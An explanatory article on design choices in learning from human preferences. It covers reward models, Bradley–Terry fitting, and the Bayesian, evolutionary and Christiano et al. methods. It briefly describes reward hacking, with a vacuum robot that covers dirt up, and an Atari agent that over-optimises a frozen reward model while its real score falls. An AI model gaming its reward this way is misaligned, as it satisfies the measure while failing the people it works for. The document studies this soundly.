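# Design choices in learning from human preferences

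## The choices that define a preference learner

Learning from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. The judgements take the place of a hand-written reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. Early work dealt mostly with games and robots, and researchers began applying the methods to language models around 2019. The field has two overlapping names. Preference-based reinforcement learning dates from 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the broader term because it also covers ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

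Anyone can recognise when a robot arm has done a good job of carrying a full cup of tea across a table to someone, but it is hard to write down what makes the delivery good. A formula could award a point for the delivered cup and subtract something for spilled tea and a little for every second taken. The designer then has to decide how many seconds a spill is worth, and the arm may behave quite differently depending on the answer. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists this kind of trade-off among the standard difficulties of reward design. Another is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. The survey's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up.

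Asking people removes the need for a formula, but the designer still has choices to make. Before the arm moves, the designer must decide what a person will look at (a whole delivery, a two-second clip, or a single pose) and how the person can reply (by choosing left or right, giving a score out of ten, or pushing the arm). The designer must also choose what the program will fit to the replies, and whether to ask the person again later, when the arm moves differently.

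### Policy, trajectory and reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At any moment the arm is in some state (its joint angles, the position of the cup) and takes an action (a command to its motors), which leads to a new state. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that picks actions given the state, and today it is usually a neural network. One full run produces a trajectory, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and a segment is a short clip cut from it. A reward is a number attached to each step. Added up over a trajectory, the rewards make the return:

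$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold because that brings more reward. This is forward reinforcement learning, in which the reward is given and the policy has to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The thermostat's reward is simple enough to write down in one line, but the tea-carrying arm's reward has to come from people's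 judgements.

The same terms apply to a language model that writes summaries. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire summary, and the summary receives a single reward, so a trajectory is normally one step long.

### What the program learns

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods in the literature into three groups, according to whether the program fits a policy, a preference model or a utility function to the preferences it has collected.

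Learning a policy directly is the shortest route. The program adjusts the policy until its behaviour agrees as closely as possible with the preferences people stated, and the arm can then run it. But during learning the program has no model of the person's taste, so it can only find out whether a new kind of movement is good by asking again. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that direct learning can use samples very inefficiently, and give this as the reason other methods estimate a utility first.

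A preference model takes two options and predicts how likely the person is to prefer one of them. In the 2017 survey, it compares two actions in the same state, so fitting it is an ordinary classification problem. A separate step must then turn the pairwise predictions into a decision. For example, if a robot arm has four possible movements, the model can predict the winner of all six pairings, and the arm can make the movement with the most wins.

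A utility function gives each trajectory, or each step of one, a number of its own, and the fitting tries to give preferred behaviour the higher number. Later work mostly says "reward model". All of forward reinforcement learning is still to come at this point. In exchange, the program can score as many new trajectories as it likes without troubling anybody, although a policy trained on approximate scores also takes over their errors. Wirth and colleagues avoided the word "reward" on purpose. The estimate can shift during training as the person's apparent standard shifts, and it doesn't have to recover what the person truly cares about, so long as it leads to the same best policy. (Some papers on language models use "preference model" for a function that scores a single response. In the terms used here that is a reward model.)

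Reward models came to dominate preference learning. Kaufmann and colleagues, who mainly cover work published after 2017, restrict their survey to methods in which a learned reward model is the only source of information about the objective. They also require that people give feedback interactively during training and that the agent never has to wait for it. These criteria exclude learning from demonstrations alone and adding human hints to an existing reward, and they leave direct policy learning at the margin. Kaufmann and colleagues say researchers hardly practised direct policy learning for a long time, until work on language models revived it. They favour the two-step construction because ordinary supervised learning can fit the reward model, engineers can test it in isolation, and the agent can keep practising on behaviour that nobody has labelled.

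So their survey covers one large part of the field. Recent papers tend to divide the whole field more simply. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) and *RoDiF* (2026), which is about fine-tuning robot policies, both divide earlier work into methods that learn a reward and methods that learn a policy directly. This division leaves out pairwise preference models, though the problem itself doesn't rule them out.

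### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

The tea delivery can lead to quite different questions, and a question's difficulty for the person is almost unrelated to its difficulty for the algorithm.

An action preference compares two actions in one state. For example, a person might judge whether it is better to lift or slide a full cup from the arm's current position. If the answers account for long-term effects, choosing the preferred action in every state gives the best policy, so the algorithm only has to generalise to states that nobody asked about. But the person must then predict how the rest of the delivery will go. If she judges only the immediate effect, her answers are hard to combine, because they provide no way to weigh a preference in one state against a preference in another.

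With a state preference, the person says which of two situations she would rather see, such as the cup above the middle of the table or the cup near its edge. She no longer has to compare single movements, but she still has to imagine what comes next. The algorithm learns something about how distant parts of the task compare, but acting on this requires knowing which actions lead to which states. Short-sighted answers are a problem here too, because the algorithm can't determine from them whether passing once through an excellent position is better than spending a long time in fairly good ones.

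A trajectory preference compares two complete deliveries. The person can see everything she needs to compare them, including whether the movement was smooth or jerky. Wirth and colleagues judge this kind of preference the least demanding for the expert and the most widely used. It is also the most general, because an action preference is a trajectory preference over trajectories one step long. The difficulty shifts to the algorithm, which has to work out which states or actions were responsible for the person's preference, a task known as the temporal credit assignment problem. If the arm receives ten commands a second and a delivery takes twenty seconds, the algorithm has to spread the person's single answer over 200 commands in each clip, of which perhaps three made the difference.

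One way round the problem is to ignore the order of events. The program scores a whole trajectory from a few summary features and searches for policies whose trajectories score well. The other common way is to write the utility of a trajectory as a sum over its steps,

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{t} u(s_t, a_t),$$

and to let the fitting distribute the credit. Movements that keep turning up in preferred deliveries end up with high values of $u$, and standard reinforcement learning can then treat those values as rewards. This works if the person's verdict really is a sum of small verdicts, each depending only on the state and action of the moment (the Markov property). Someone who forgives one hesitation but not two breaks the assumption. So does someone who notices tea on the floor where the arm has no sensor.

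Unequal starting points also make preferences harder to interpret. If one delivery began with the cup already close to its destination, the preference may reflect luck rather than skill. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states. Language-model training avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt. Shorter clips generally make credit assignment easier because fewer steps could account for the preference. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that short clips also remove context the person may need, and that judging single steps is often tedious.

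### The question and the form of the answer

What the person sees and how they reply are separate design choices, though the word "comparison" often covers both. The query type is what the person judges, such as two clips, one answer or one reasoning step. The feedback type is the form of the reply. A person who sees two clips side by side might pick the better one, with or without the option of "about equal", or use a slider to show how much better it is. A person who sees a single clip might give it a mark out of ten or a thumbs-up, or correct the motion by moving the robot arm by hand.

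*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) distinguishes the pair of trajectories, written $Q$, from the response, written $q$. Its method also works for rankings, ordinal ratings and corrections, if there is a formula for the probability of each response under a given reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* adds demonstrations and terminations (the person stops the agent) to these types of response, and Metz and colleagues have proposed nine dimensions for classifying them all.

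Small decisions about the form of feedback change the data. Designers commonly count "about equal" as half a vote for each clip, but discard the query if the person answers that the clips can't be compared. They can convert marks out of ten into a ranking, and a ranking into pairwise preferences, but they can't recover the marks from the pairs. However, Wirth and colleagues doubted whether people can reliably convey the extra information that a finer scale seems to carry. Marking also requires a person to keep a steady standard from one clip to the next, while a comparison only requires judging two clips against each other. Each comparison gives fairly little information, so designs that rely on comparisons usually need many answers.

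### One pass or repeated rounds

In staged learning, each phase finishes before the next begins. People judge a set of behaviours, the program fits a reward model to their judgements, and the policy trains against that model. Iterative learning repeats these phases, or runs them at the same time, so that new judgements cover the current policy's behaviour. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an iterative loop. In each episode, the agent flies a new trajectory with its latest policy, and the judge immediately compares it with several older trajectories drawn at random. The program updates the reward model, a decision tree, using every comparison collected so far, and the agent then trains on the updated tree. The loop ends when the budget of comparisons or episodes runs out.

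The main argument for repeating is that a reward model is reliable only near behaviour that people have judged. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game, the best from several runs, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game fell sharply. Over-optimisation is the point at which raising the learned score further makes behaviour worse by the true standard. New human judgements at that point would have taught the reward model to give the agent's new behaviour a low score.

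Iteration, though, requires people to remain available and the policy to learn from a reward that keeps changing. It also requires a way to choose which behaviour to ask about next. Picking pairs at random is simple, while active selection picks the pairs whose answers the program should learn most from. According to Lambert, developers of language models accepted a staged recipe as standard around the release of ChatGPT, but by 2026 leading models went through many rounds of training.

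### Fresh responses and fresh judgements

The words "online" and "offline" cause much confusion in this literature because writers use them to describe both whether the current policy has just produced the responses and whether people are still giving judgements during training.

A staged pipeline can sample online from its policy while its human labels stay fixed. Suppose a company is training a summariser. In March, people compare 10,000 pairs of summaries, and in April, engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons. In May, the policy trains by writing a million new summaries, and the reward model scores every one. The policy learns from these summaries moments after writing them, but the human judgements are two months old, and nobody has read any of the May summaries.

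Sources differ on whether the May run counts as online. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for settings where developers can collect additional preference data, which would make the run offline. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) would also classify it as offline, and explains that developers gather the labels once and store them because the cost of asking people about every response is usually prohibitive. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses "online" to describe the sampling, which makes the run online. The run is also online under the definition Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) give in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, which requires only that either the human judge or a learned substitute can give feedback during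 training. It is safer to ask separately how the responses are sampled and whether new human preferences can be collected during training.

| | People judge beforehand | People judge during training |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | The program fits a fixed file of compared responses | People label old responses as training calls for them |
| Responses from the current policy | A reward model fitted earlier scores new responses | People compare the newest responses |

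The top right cell is rare in practice. The choice of algorithm doesn't determine whether a method learns from stored or fresh responses. Developers usually run methods without a reward model on a stored file, but Gao and colleagues stress that these methods can also learn from fresh responses if an evaluator is available to compare them. They add that responses drawn from the starting model no longer count as the policy's own once training has changed the policy.

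### From choices to scores

A reward model has to get from "she chose the left clip" to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every option has a score and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

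Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If a reward model scores the left delivery 1.2 and the right one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that the person will choose the left one with probability 0.69.

Fitting consists of adjusting the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

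$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the person chose the left delivery, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If she chose the right one, it is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. A more surprising choice also changes the scores more, because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is the probability the model gave to the rejected delivery. That is 0.31 when she picks the left delivery and 0.69 when she picks the right. An answer of "about equal" can be counted as half of each loss, which pulls the two scores together.

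Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss. If both deliveries' scores rise by 10, to 11.2 and 10.4, the difference is still 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own, and scores from two separately trained reward models can't be compared directly. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts without affecting the loss. The constant doesn't affect forward reinforcement learning either, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

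Rewards that the program learns for each step are an exception. A constant added to every step's reward cancels when the two clips have equal length, so the comparisons don't reveal it. But if full runs vary in length, a positive constant rewards the policy for prolonging the delivery and a negative one rewards it for cutting the delivery short, so the designer has to set the constant some other way.

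Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability, which rises to 0.83 at scores of 2.4 and 0.8. The spread of the scores therefore reflects how consistent the person is, and some versions represent this with a separate parameter, a rationality coefficient that multiplies all scores. At zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high values she nearly always picks the better one.

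How well this model fits people is an open question. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it rests on the assumption that people perceive the value of each option with a particular kind of random noise, and that the other options on offer don't affect the relative odds of any two. They note that human choices may well violate this. Researchers have tried other curves in place of the logistic one, such as that of the normal distribution. The standard version scores a trajectory by its return, but Knox and colleagues have proposed using its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best policy's. Even if the curve were exactly right, the loss would measure only how well the scores predict choices within pairs that people saw, while forward reinforcement learning maximises those scores over behaviour that nobody saw. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch may produce suboptimal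 policies.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't commit a designer to a separate reward model. Several methods of direct policy learning use the same formula and fit the policy itself to the choices. The link between answers and scores is one more setting, alongside those that came before it:

- what the program learns: a policy, a reward model or a preference model
- the schedule: staged or iterative
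- the source of the responses: a stored set or the current policy
- the timing of the human judgements: all beforehand, or during training as well
- the query type: actions, states, segments, whole trajectories, single responses or reasoning steps
- the feedback type: a choice, a ranking, a rating, a correction or a demonstration
- the selection of queries: at random or by how much the answer should teach
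- the assumed link between answers and scores: Bradley–Terry, another curve, or none

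## Learning a policy directly from compared trajectories

The most direct way to learn a policy from comparisons is to treat each answer as evidence about the policy itself. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assume that the person has a target behaviour in mind, such as a particular way of carrying the tea, and that some setting of the policy's parameters would produce it. Their program keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings and narrows it with every answer, without ever learning a reward. The method is direct and iterative, and in each query the person chooses between two short clips.

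The person only has to recognise which clip comes closer to the desired behaviour. She doesn't have to demonstrate it, which can be very hard with a many-jointed robot. Earlier work had asked experts about runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each part of the state space. Wilson and colleagues wanted to replace these runs with snippets that a person can take in easily.

### The loop

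The policy is a simple formula with a list of adjustable weights, $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\phi(s)\cdot\theta_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\phi(s)\cdot\theta_b)}$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state, and each action $a$ has its own weights $\theta_a$. The action with the largest weighted sum is the most probable. Before any questions, the program assumes that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, so policies with very large weights start out improbable. This is the prior. The distribution after some answers have come in is the posterior, and it takes the prior's place in the loop:

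1. The program picks a starting state from a distribution that the designer has supplied.
2. It draws two policies at random from the current posterior.
3. It runs both in a simulator for $K$ steps from that same state.
4. The person watches the two clips and chooses the one closer to her target.
5. The program adds the answer to its file, recomputes the posterior from the whole file, and starts again.

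Drawing policies from the posterior concentrates the questions on those that are still plausible given the answers so far. The program can also generate many pairs and use a query selection criterion to ask only about the most promising one.

### How an answer changes the odds

To update the posterior, the program needs the probability that a person with target policy $\theta$ would give a particular answer. Wilson and colleagues get this from a distance between trajectories, which adds up the differences in state and action at each step:

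$$f(\xi, \xi') = \sum_t \left( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \right)$$

Policies can be random, so the distance from a clip $\xi$ to a policy is an average over the trajectories that the policy would produce from the clip's starting state, $d(\xi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\xi, \xi^*)]$. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2, \theta) - d(\xi_1, \theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

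where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\sigma$ sets how often the person errs. A policy is likely to be the target if its own trajectories lie closer to the chosen clip than to the rejected one. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares distances to a policy's behaviour instead of learned scores.

Suppose only three policies are possible for lifting the cup. Policy A raises it 1 cm per step, B 2 cm and C 4 cm. Each clip lasts three steps and starts with the cup on the table. For simplicity, the distance between clips counts only the cup's height. After each step, the cup is at 1, 2 and 3 cm in A's clip and at 4, 8 and 12 cm in C's, so the distance between the two clips is 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 cm. The same calculation gives 6 cm between A and B and 12 cm between B and C. Let $\sigma$ be 10 cm and let each policy have a prior probability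 of one third. The program shows a clip from A and a clip from C, and the person chooses A's.

| Policy | Distance to chosen clip | Distance to rejected clip | Probability of this answer | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 18 cm | Φ(1.8) = 0.964 | 0.56 |
| B | 6 cm | 12 cm | Φ(0.6) = 0.726 | 0.42 |
| C | 18 cm | 0 cm | Φ(−1.8) = 0.036 | 0.02 |

Each posterior value is the prior times the probability of the answer, divided by the sum of these products over all three policies. C now has very little probability. B has risen from 0.33 to 0.42, although the person has not seen a clip of it, because the distance function relates B's behaviour to clips from other policies. If the next query compares clips from A and B and she chooses B's, the same calculation gives B 0.64 and A 0.32.

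With a dozen or more continuous weights, nobody can list the candidates in a table. Wilson and colleagues use Hybrid Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wanders through the space of weights and visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. The gradient of the log posterior steers the walk towards probable regions. Its hardest part is the gradient of the average distance:

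$$\nabla_\theta\, d(\xi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(\xi, \xi^*) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid s^*_t) \right]$$

The laws of motion don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the formula, and the program can estimate the gradient by running the candidate policy in the simulator and averaging. It has to do this for every recorded comparison. After the last question, the program returns the most probable policy among those it has sampled.

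### Results on four simulated tasks

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard control problems. They compared random queries with queries selected in two ways: by looking for policies whose clips differ greatly, and by looking for the query expected to change the posterior most.

| Task | Policy weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing a two-link robot into a handstand | 12 | 25 random queries were enough, and selection helped little |
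| Mountain Car: rock an underpowered car out of a valley | 16 | 50 queries selected by expected change matched more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 12 | selected queries brought much faster learning |
| Bicycle: keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | random and selected queries did about equally well |

The program learned the target policy in all four tasks, even from random queries. Clips were 10 steps long in most tasks and 300 in Bicycle, where 300 steps cover only a few seconds of riding. In Mountain Car, many weight settings produce nearly the same behaviour, so random queries often showed two clips that were hard to tell apart. Selecting queries by expected change worked slightly better than selecting them by difference in every task except Bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

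A simulated expert answered all of these queries. For each task, Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal target policy by hand, and the expert compared the clips with that policy's trajectories, using the same distance and the same kind of random error that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the inference works, and how many answers it needs, when the learner's model of the person is exactly right, but not what happens when a person judges by some other standard. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, borrowed the form of the queries but thought it unclear whether the method could work with real human feedback or extend to complex tasks.

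### What the method requires

The distance function is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose the person's target delivery passes to the left of a vase. A clip that passes safely to the right may be just as good to her, yet it is far from the target at every step. A clip that follows the target path exactly but tips the cup at the last moment is very close to the target, even though it spills the tea. The designer could give the cup's angle more weight, but would then have to decide how many centimetres of detour a degree of tilt is worth, which is the kind of trade-off that using preferences was supposed to remove. Wirth and colleagues point out that in many domains, defining a meaningful distance requires a lot of knowledge about the task. They add that Euclidean distance is hard to use when states have many dimensions, and that a suitable measure may be hard to define when states aren't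 continuous.

The policy also has to be small. The largest in the experiments had 100 weights, applied to hand-designed features. For Mountain Car, the features were the car's position, its velocity and several products of their powers. Methods that search directly among policies ignore the step-by-step structure of the task and need many trials. Wirth and colleagues therefore give about a hundred parameters as the usual limit for these methods, while even a modest neural network has thousands.

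Finally, the program must be able to put the system into a chosen state. Both clips in a query start from the same state, and each time the program tests a candidate against an old answer, it runs the candidate from the state where that query began. A simulator can do this easily, but a real arm would need someone to put the cup back and refill it. The designer must also know which states are worth starting from. Most configurations of the bicycle lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, so clips from those states are little help in judging which policy is better. Wilson and colleagues therefore restricted the starting states to ones near balance. Christiano and colleagues note that in high-dimensional tasks, a randomly chosen state is usually one the system could never reach.

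### Ranking policies without a distance

A policy can also be learned directly without any distance function. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013), in *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, start from an evolution strategy, a search method that generates a population of candidate policies, keeps the best few and uses them to produce the next population. Such a search usually ranks the candidates by average reward. But it only uses the ranking, so comparisons can supply that instead. One policy beats another if a run of the first is more likely to be preferred to a run of the second than the reverse. The program estimates this from $n$ runs of each policy:

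$$\hat{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\tau_i \succ \tau'_j\right]$$

If neither run is better than the other, the pair counts as half a win for each. Wins can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the program ranks each policy by the number of rivals it beats. A "racing" procedure decides how many runs to collect. It puts a confidence interval around each estimated win rate and stops sampling a policy once it can tell, with high probability, whether that policy is among the best few. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the procedure selects the right policies with a chosen probability if no two are exactly evenly matched and the limit on runs is high enough.

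Their test was a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose that shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. A fixed rule supplied the preferences. It ranked survival above death, and between two survivors it ranked one treatment higher only if that treatment was at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. In the 2013 experiment, after 5,000 training episodes, 20.9% of the virtual patients died within six months when evolutionary search used these preferences, compared with 28.3% when the same search used numerical rewards and 25.9% with preference-based policy iteration, a method that learns to predict the better of two actions. The twelve-month death rates were close, at 71.1%, 72.4% and 69.5% respectively.

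The 2014 paper also tested a less deadly version of the simulated disease, and the results make a good case for using preferences. The two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than all the others, yet by total numerical reward they did no better than random or constant doses. The reward function subtracted 60 points for a death and added 5 or 15 for various improvements in health. Busa-Fekete and colleagues took this as a sign that these numbers didn't express the real objective.

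But these comparisons were made automatically by a rule, so they took no human effort. The program could collect up to 100 runs per policy, and comparing every run of one policy with every run of another takes 10,000 judgements. A rule can produce these almost instantly, whereas a person taking four seconds over each would need about eleven hours for a single pair of policies. Even with that many judgements, a simple 95% confidence interval would extend 14 percentage points either side of the estimated win rate, so a 60% win rate wouldn't be enough to conclude that one policy was better.

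The problem gets worse once the search replaces policies 3 and 5 with policies 8 and 9, because knowing that policy 3 beats policy 5 doesn't help compare the new ones. Wirth and colleagues identify this as the reason the approach needs so many preferences. Under the method of Wilson and colleagues, an old answer stays useful because the program can measure how far any new policy's behaviour is from the two old clips. The method can reuse answers across policies only if the designer can write down a distance function.

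### Why a learned reward looked cheaper

A learned reward also lets what is learned about one policy inform the evaluation of others, but the program fits it to the answers instead of receiving it from the designer. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) already used this approach when the Bayesian method appeared. Their agent demonstrates a candidate policy, the expert ranks it against the best so far, and the program uses the rankings to learn an approximate return that guides its search for the next candidate. Busa-Fekete and colleagues themselves suggested training a model to replace the source of preferences when answers are hard to obtain, as with a human expert.

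According to Wirth and colleagues, the Bayesian method also discards every trajectory it doesn't use in a query, while a program with a reward model can learn from those too. This matters more as tasks grow. Christiano and colleagues argue that asking people for the reward directly is prohibitively expensive when an agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A learned reward can also remain useful after the machine changes. If the tea arm gets a heavier gripper, the policy's old weights may no longer produce a good delivery, but a penalty for spilling tea still applies.

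Learning a reward model takes fewer human answers per hour of practice than learning a policy directly, but the total number can still be larger. Wilson and colleagues needed only 25 to 50 answers on their easier tasks, where the designer had supplied good features, a small policy and a distance function. A neural reward model doesn't have these, so it needs more comparisons. The case against direct learning also rested on the methods available at the time. Direct preference optimisation later made stored comparisons reusable without a distance function, by deriving a response's score from the probability that the policy gives it.

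## Learning a reward while the agent trains on Atari and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained agents on the model's scores in Atari games and on simulated robots. Their method is iterative and doesn't use the distance function that the Bayesian method needs. The two clips in a pair almost never start from the same state, so the program doesn't have to reset the robot for each query.

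The agents received no reward from the game or the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues also removed other clues to the goal. Episodes in these benchmarks often end when the robot falls over or the player dies, so an agent can learn what to avoid from the endings alone. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons, and they blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Removing early endings also makes all runs equally long, so the undetermined constant in the step rewards adds the same amount to every run's total and doesn't affect which behavior is best.

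### Three processes at once

The work is divided among three processes:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. A selection procedure cuts clips from the agent's latest trajectories, pairs them up and sends some of the pairs to a person.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's score equal to the sum of its predicted rewards.

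The agent sends trajectories to the selection procedure, people's answers go to the fitting process, and the updated reward model goes back to the agent. These processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training while people decide on their answers.

For each pair, the person picks one clip, calls a tie or says that she can't tell. Contractors gave most of the answers after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and, if that was close, whichever was higher. Contractors labelling Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. To deal with unequal starting points, they were also told to judge only what happened within the clip, regardless of how the agent had got there or, for example, how many lives it had left.

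People compared behaviours most often at the beginning. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The planned labelling rate then fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames and a quarter after 6 million. For Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 comparisons came from an untrained policy. The reward was fitted to only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that answers about the agent's current behaviour had enough influence.

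### Fitting a reward the agent can use

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the same set of comparisons, and the agent's reward is the average of their outputs. Their predictions tend to differ on behaviour that few comparisons cover. The selection procedure therefore draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the winner, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 50%, the variance is zero and the person is unlikely to see the pair.

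Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for mistakes. In the plain version, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the difference between the clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The modified version assumes that 10% of answers are random, half of which will be right by luck:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = 0.9\,\sigma(R_1 - R_2) + 0.05$$

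Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their summed rewards, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function. Suppose the model scores a clean delivery of tea 5 points above a spilled one, and the person picks the spill by accident. Under the plain formula, this answer has a probability of 0.007 and a loss of 5.0, and the fitting pushes the two scores strongly towards each other. With the allowance, the probability is 0.056, the loss is 2.9, and the push is about nine times weaker. The allowance also keeps the loss from any one answer below 3.0, however large the difference in scores.

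Comparisons don't determine the rewards' zero point and only loosely determine their scale, so the program normalises each network's output before averaging. Otherwise, a network whose outputs varied more would dominate the average. The program then keeps the combined reward at a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This let Christiano and colleagues keep the settings that already worked for reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward.

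The reward still changes as the answers come in, so a movement that earned 0.5 early in training may earn −0.2 later. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore uses policy gradient methods, with advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimisation for the robots. These methods are "on-policy", which means they update the policy from trajectories it has just produced and then discard them, so every update can use recent rewards. The paper adjusts only one setting, a bonus for random behaviour on the robotics tasks, because an agent that has settled into one way of moving may never discover what the revised reward favours.

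### Close to the true reward on robots, uneven on Atari

To measure success, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that have a reward function but hid it from the agent. They compared training on human labels, on synthetic labels from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

On the eight robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. People had been asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped the agent learn to walk. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The suggested explanation is that the learned reward also gives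 credit to behaviour that usually comes just before something good, so the agent is rewarded sooner.

Atari was harder:

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | came near it eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | never matched it, though the agent often passed the first level |
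| Breakout | never matched it; the agent scored 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | learned with difficulty, because random driving rarely passes another car |

On most games, agents trained with 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained with the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of learning algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

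Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the curves from synthetic labels average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. The failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro could therefore be partly due to chance or to the particular contractors. In an independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, an agent also learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and to keep alongside other cars in Enduro from human labels.

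Christiano and colleagues trained agents to perform three behaviours that have no ready-made reward. They gave the answers themselves and judged the results from videos. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and learning to keep level with other cars took about 1,300.

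The 5,500 Atari comparisons cover at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.5%. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours' work at the US minimum wage, and that computing cost about $25. They argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit at those prices.

### Changing one choice at a time

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and retrained. All these ablations used synthetic labels, which a program generated from the true reward. They used 700 labels and five runs on the robots, and 5,500 labels and three runs on Atari. The ablations can show how a choice affects the fitting, but not whether it makes clips confusing or tiring for human labelers.

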